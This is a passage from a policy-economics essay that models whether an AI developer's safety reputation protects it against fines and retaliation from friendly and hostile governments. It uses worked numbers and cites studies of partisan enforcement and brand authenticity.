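Both audiences have the same power in the table, but in practice each can punish only some incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer whose agent attacks companies in Europe, while the Pentagon can refuse to buy from that developer. California's attorney general can act when a large developer breaks its published framework. If the hostile audience had no power over an incident, that audience's *L* would be zero and the brand would be worth 4 − 3 = 1. If only the hostile audience had power, the brand would be worth −5.

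Milder punishment from the hostile audience would also help. The brand would break even if that audience's conservatism made it punish accidents half as severely, so that *L* was 50. A hostile audience may also have already used some of its power to punish. After the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, it could not cancel them again over an accident, though the rest of the government could still withhold a lot.

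Even within one country's courts, the type of offence affects which judges are harsher. Gormley, Kaviani and Maleki found in *The Influence of Partisanship in Corporate Prosecutions* that judges appointed by Republicans imposed fines 1,050% larger for hiring illegal immigrants, while judges appointed by Democrats imposed fines 136% larger for pollution. A conservative audience may therefore not always be lenient towards business. An AI incident that helped China might anger officials who would overlook one that harmed workers.

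### Elections

An election can replace a hostile audience with a friendly one, so the value of a safety brand depends partly on future governments. In the worked example, the hostile audience is worth −5 and a friendly replacement would be worth 4. If *q* is the probability of a friendly replacement, the expected value of the brand is 4 + 4*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 9*q* − 1, which is positive when *q* is above one ninth. A developer might reasonably keep an unpopular commitment at those odds, but it has to bear the standing cost now and may have an accident before the election.

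How quickly a company's treatment changes depends on which officials decide. Steel's *Partisan bias in securities enforcement* examines the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When control of the agency changed, a typical increase in a company's political alignment with the agency's new leaders reduced the chance of enforcement by 19% or 23%, depending on the method. Career staff, who could open investigations without approval from political appointees, showed little bias. The effect on fines was about 3% and may have been due to chance.

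If other agencies work similarly, career investigators could ask Anthropic and OpenAI the same questions, and appointees could still treat the companies differently when deciding what to do with the answers. The equal treatment of the two companies in autumn 2026 came too early in the process to rule this out.

Officials may also look for targets before an election. Cohen and Li (2021), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, found that the probability of a US bribery case against a foreign company in a senator's jurisdiction rose by 23% before congressional elections, with no such rise for comparable American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are both foreign companies in Europe, so any similar temptation there would affect them alike.

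Members of the hostile audience who lose power may return four years later and remember which companies opposed them. A developer that changed its principles with each government would have trouble persuading anyone that it was sincere, as AT&T had over abortion.

### Telling each audience what it wants to hear

A company might try to avoid the problem by presenting itself as cautious in Brussels and patriotic in Washington. There is no harm in talking about defending computer networks to one government and protecting fundamental rights to another, provided the company does both. The approach causes trouble when the two messages conflict and both audiences can hear them.

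Suppose a developer tells the hostile audience that it has never taken catastrophe very seriously, and this lowers the standing cost from 3 to 1. If the friendly audience hears about it and decides that the commitments were insincere, its *d* might fall from 0.4 to −0.1. The friendly audience is then worth −1 and the hostile one −3, for a total of −4, which is worse than the original −1.

Such messages do become public, as Anthropic found when its draft federal bill leaked. News of misconduct also spreads. The Strategic Management Society's *Yes, corporate social misbehavior harms your brand globally* describes a study of 335 subsidiaries in 109 markets, in which misconduct in a company's supply chain reduced international sales regardless of where it happened. Ordinary marketing campaigns did not repair the damage.

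### When an enemy helps

Hostility can also make a safety claim more believable, because the developer has to give up more to keep its commitment. If the hostile audience's attacks raised the friendly audience's *d* from 0.4 to 0.5, the brand in the worked example would break even despite its standing cost.

In an artificial market for sneakers, Hydock and colleagues found that a small brand had a 26% share when it took no political stand. Its share rose to 38% when people learned it had taken an authentic stand on gun control, but fell to 18% when they learned the stand was a marketing ploy. People who disagreed with a brand avoided it whether or not they thought it was sincere. A developer that proves its sincerity can therefore win over people who already agree with it, but not its opponents.

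Taking a stand with other companies makes officials less likely to retaliate, but Hydock and colleagues also found that a brand can seem less authentic if it takes the same stand as a competitor. A company that breaks with its competitors gets more credit from people who agree with it, but also more punishment from those who don't.

A safety reputation also works as insurance only if the friendly audience has some power and would still admire the company after an accident. European officials sent Anthropic the same questions they sent OpenAI, though they might have been expected to sympathize with Anthropic. So far, there is little sign that having enemies in Washington has protected the company from regulators elsewhere.

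### What one can estimate for AI developers

Outsiders know something about most terms in the model, but seldom enough. A developer can add up its spending on testing and the sales it turns down, but Anthropic has not published a full account of *c*. The chance of a minor incident is evidently high, since Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed several in 2026, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a major one.

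The law sets upper limits on some parts of *L*. The highest is the EU's maximum fine, which is almost $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue. The reactions of customers and investors to a serious accident are much harder to predict, and they could do far more damage than any fine.

The standing cost is the easiest to observe because the hostile audience has already imposed it. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Suppose the true figure is $1 billion a year, the chance of a serious incident is 5% a year, and goodwill would remove 30% of the resulting loss. The loss from an incident would then have to be about $67 billion, or $1 billion ÷ (0.05 × 0.3), for the brand's protection to cover the standing cost. Under the same assumptions, protection against the largest possible EU fine would be worth about $30 million a year, far less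 than the standing cost.

A loss of $67 billion is about 4% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, and a bad enough accident could easily cost it that much. The insurance might therefore pay for itself, but the benefit would come mainly from forgiving customers and investors, not from lenient regulators.

Most of the measured standing cost comes from Anthropic's refusal of two military uses. OpenAI also publishes a safety framework and signed the European code, and the Pentagon continued to buy from it. By allowing those uses, a developer could probably keep most of the usual safety branding for far less than $1 billion a year, but it would give up the commitment that best demonstrates its sincerity.

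The whole theory depends on the discount *d*, which nobody can yet estimate for AI. Hong and colleagues had 131 bribery cases, and their simple estimate was still only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. The European Commission has not yet fined a developer over a dangerous model. Measuring a discount of similar size would require dozens of penalties against developers with different reputations, judged by audiences with different politics.
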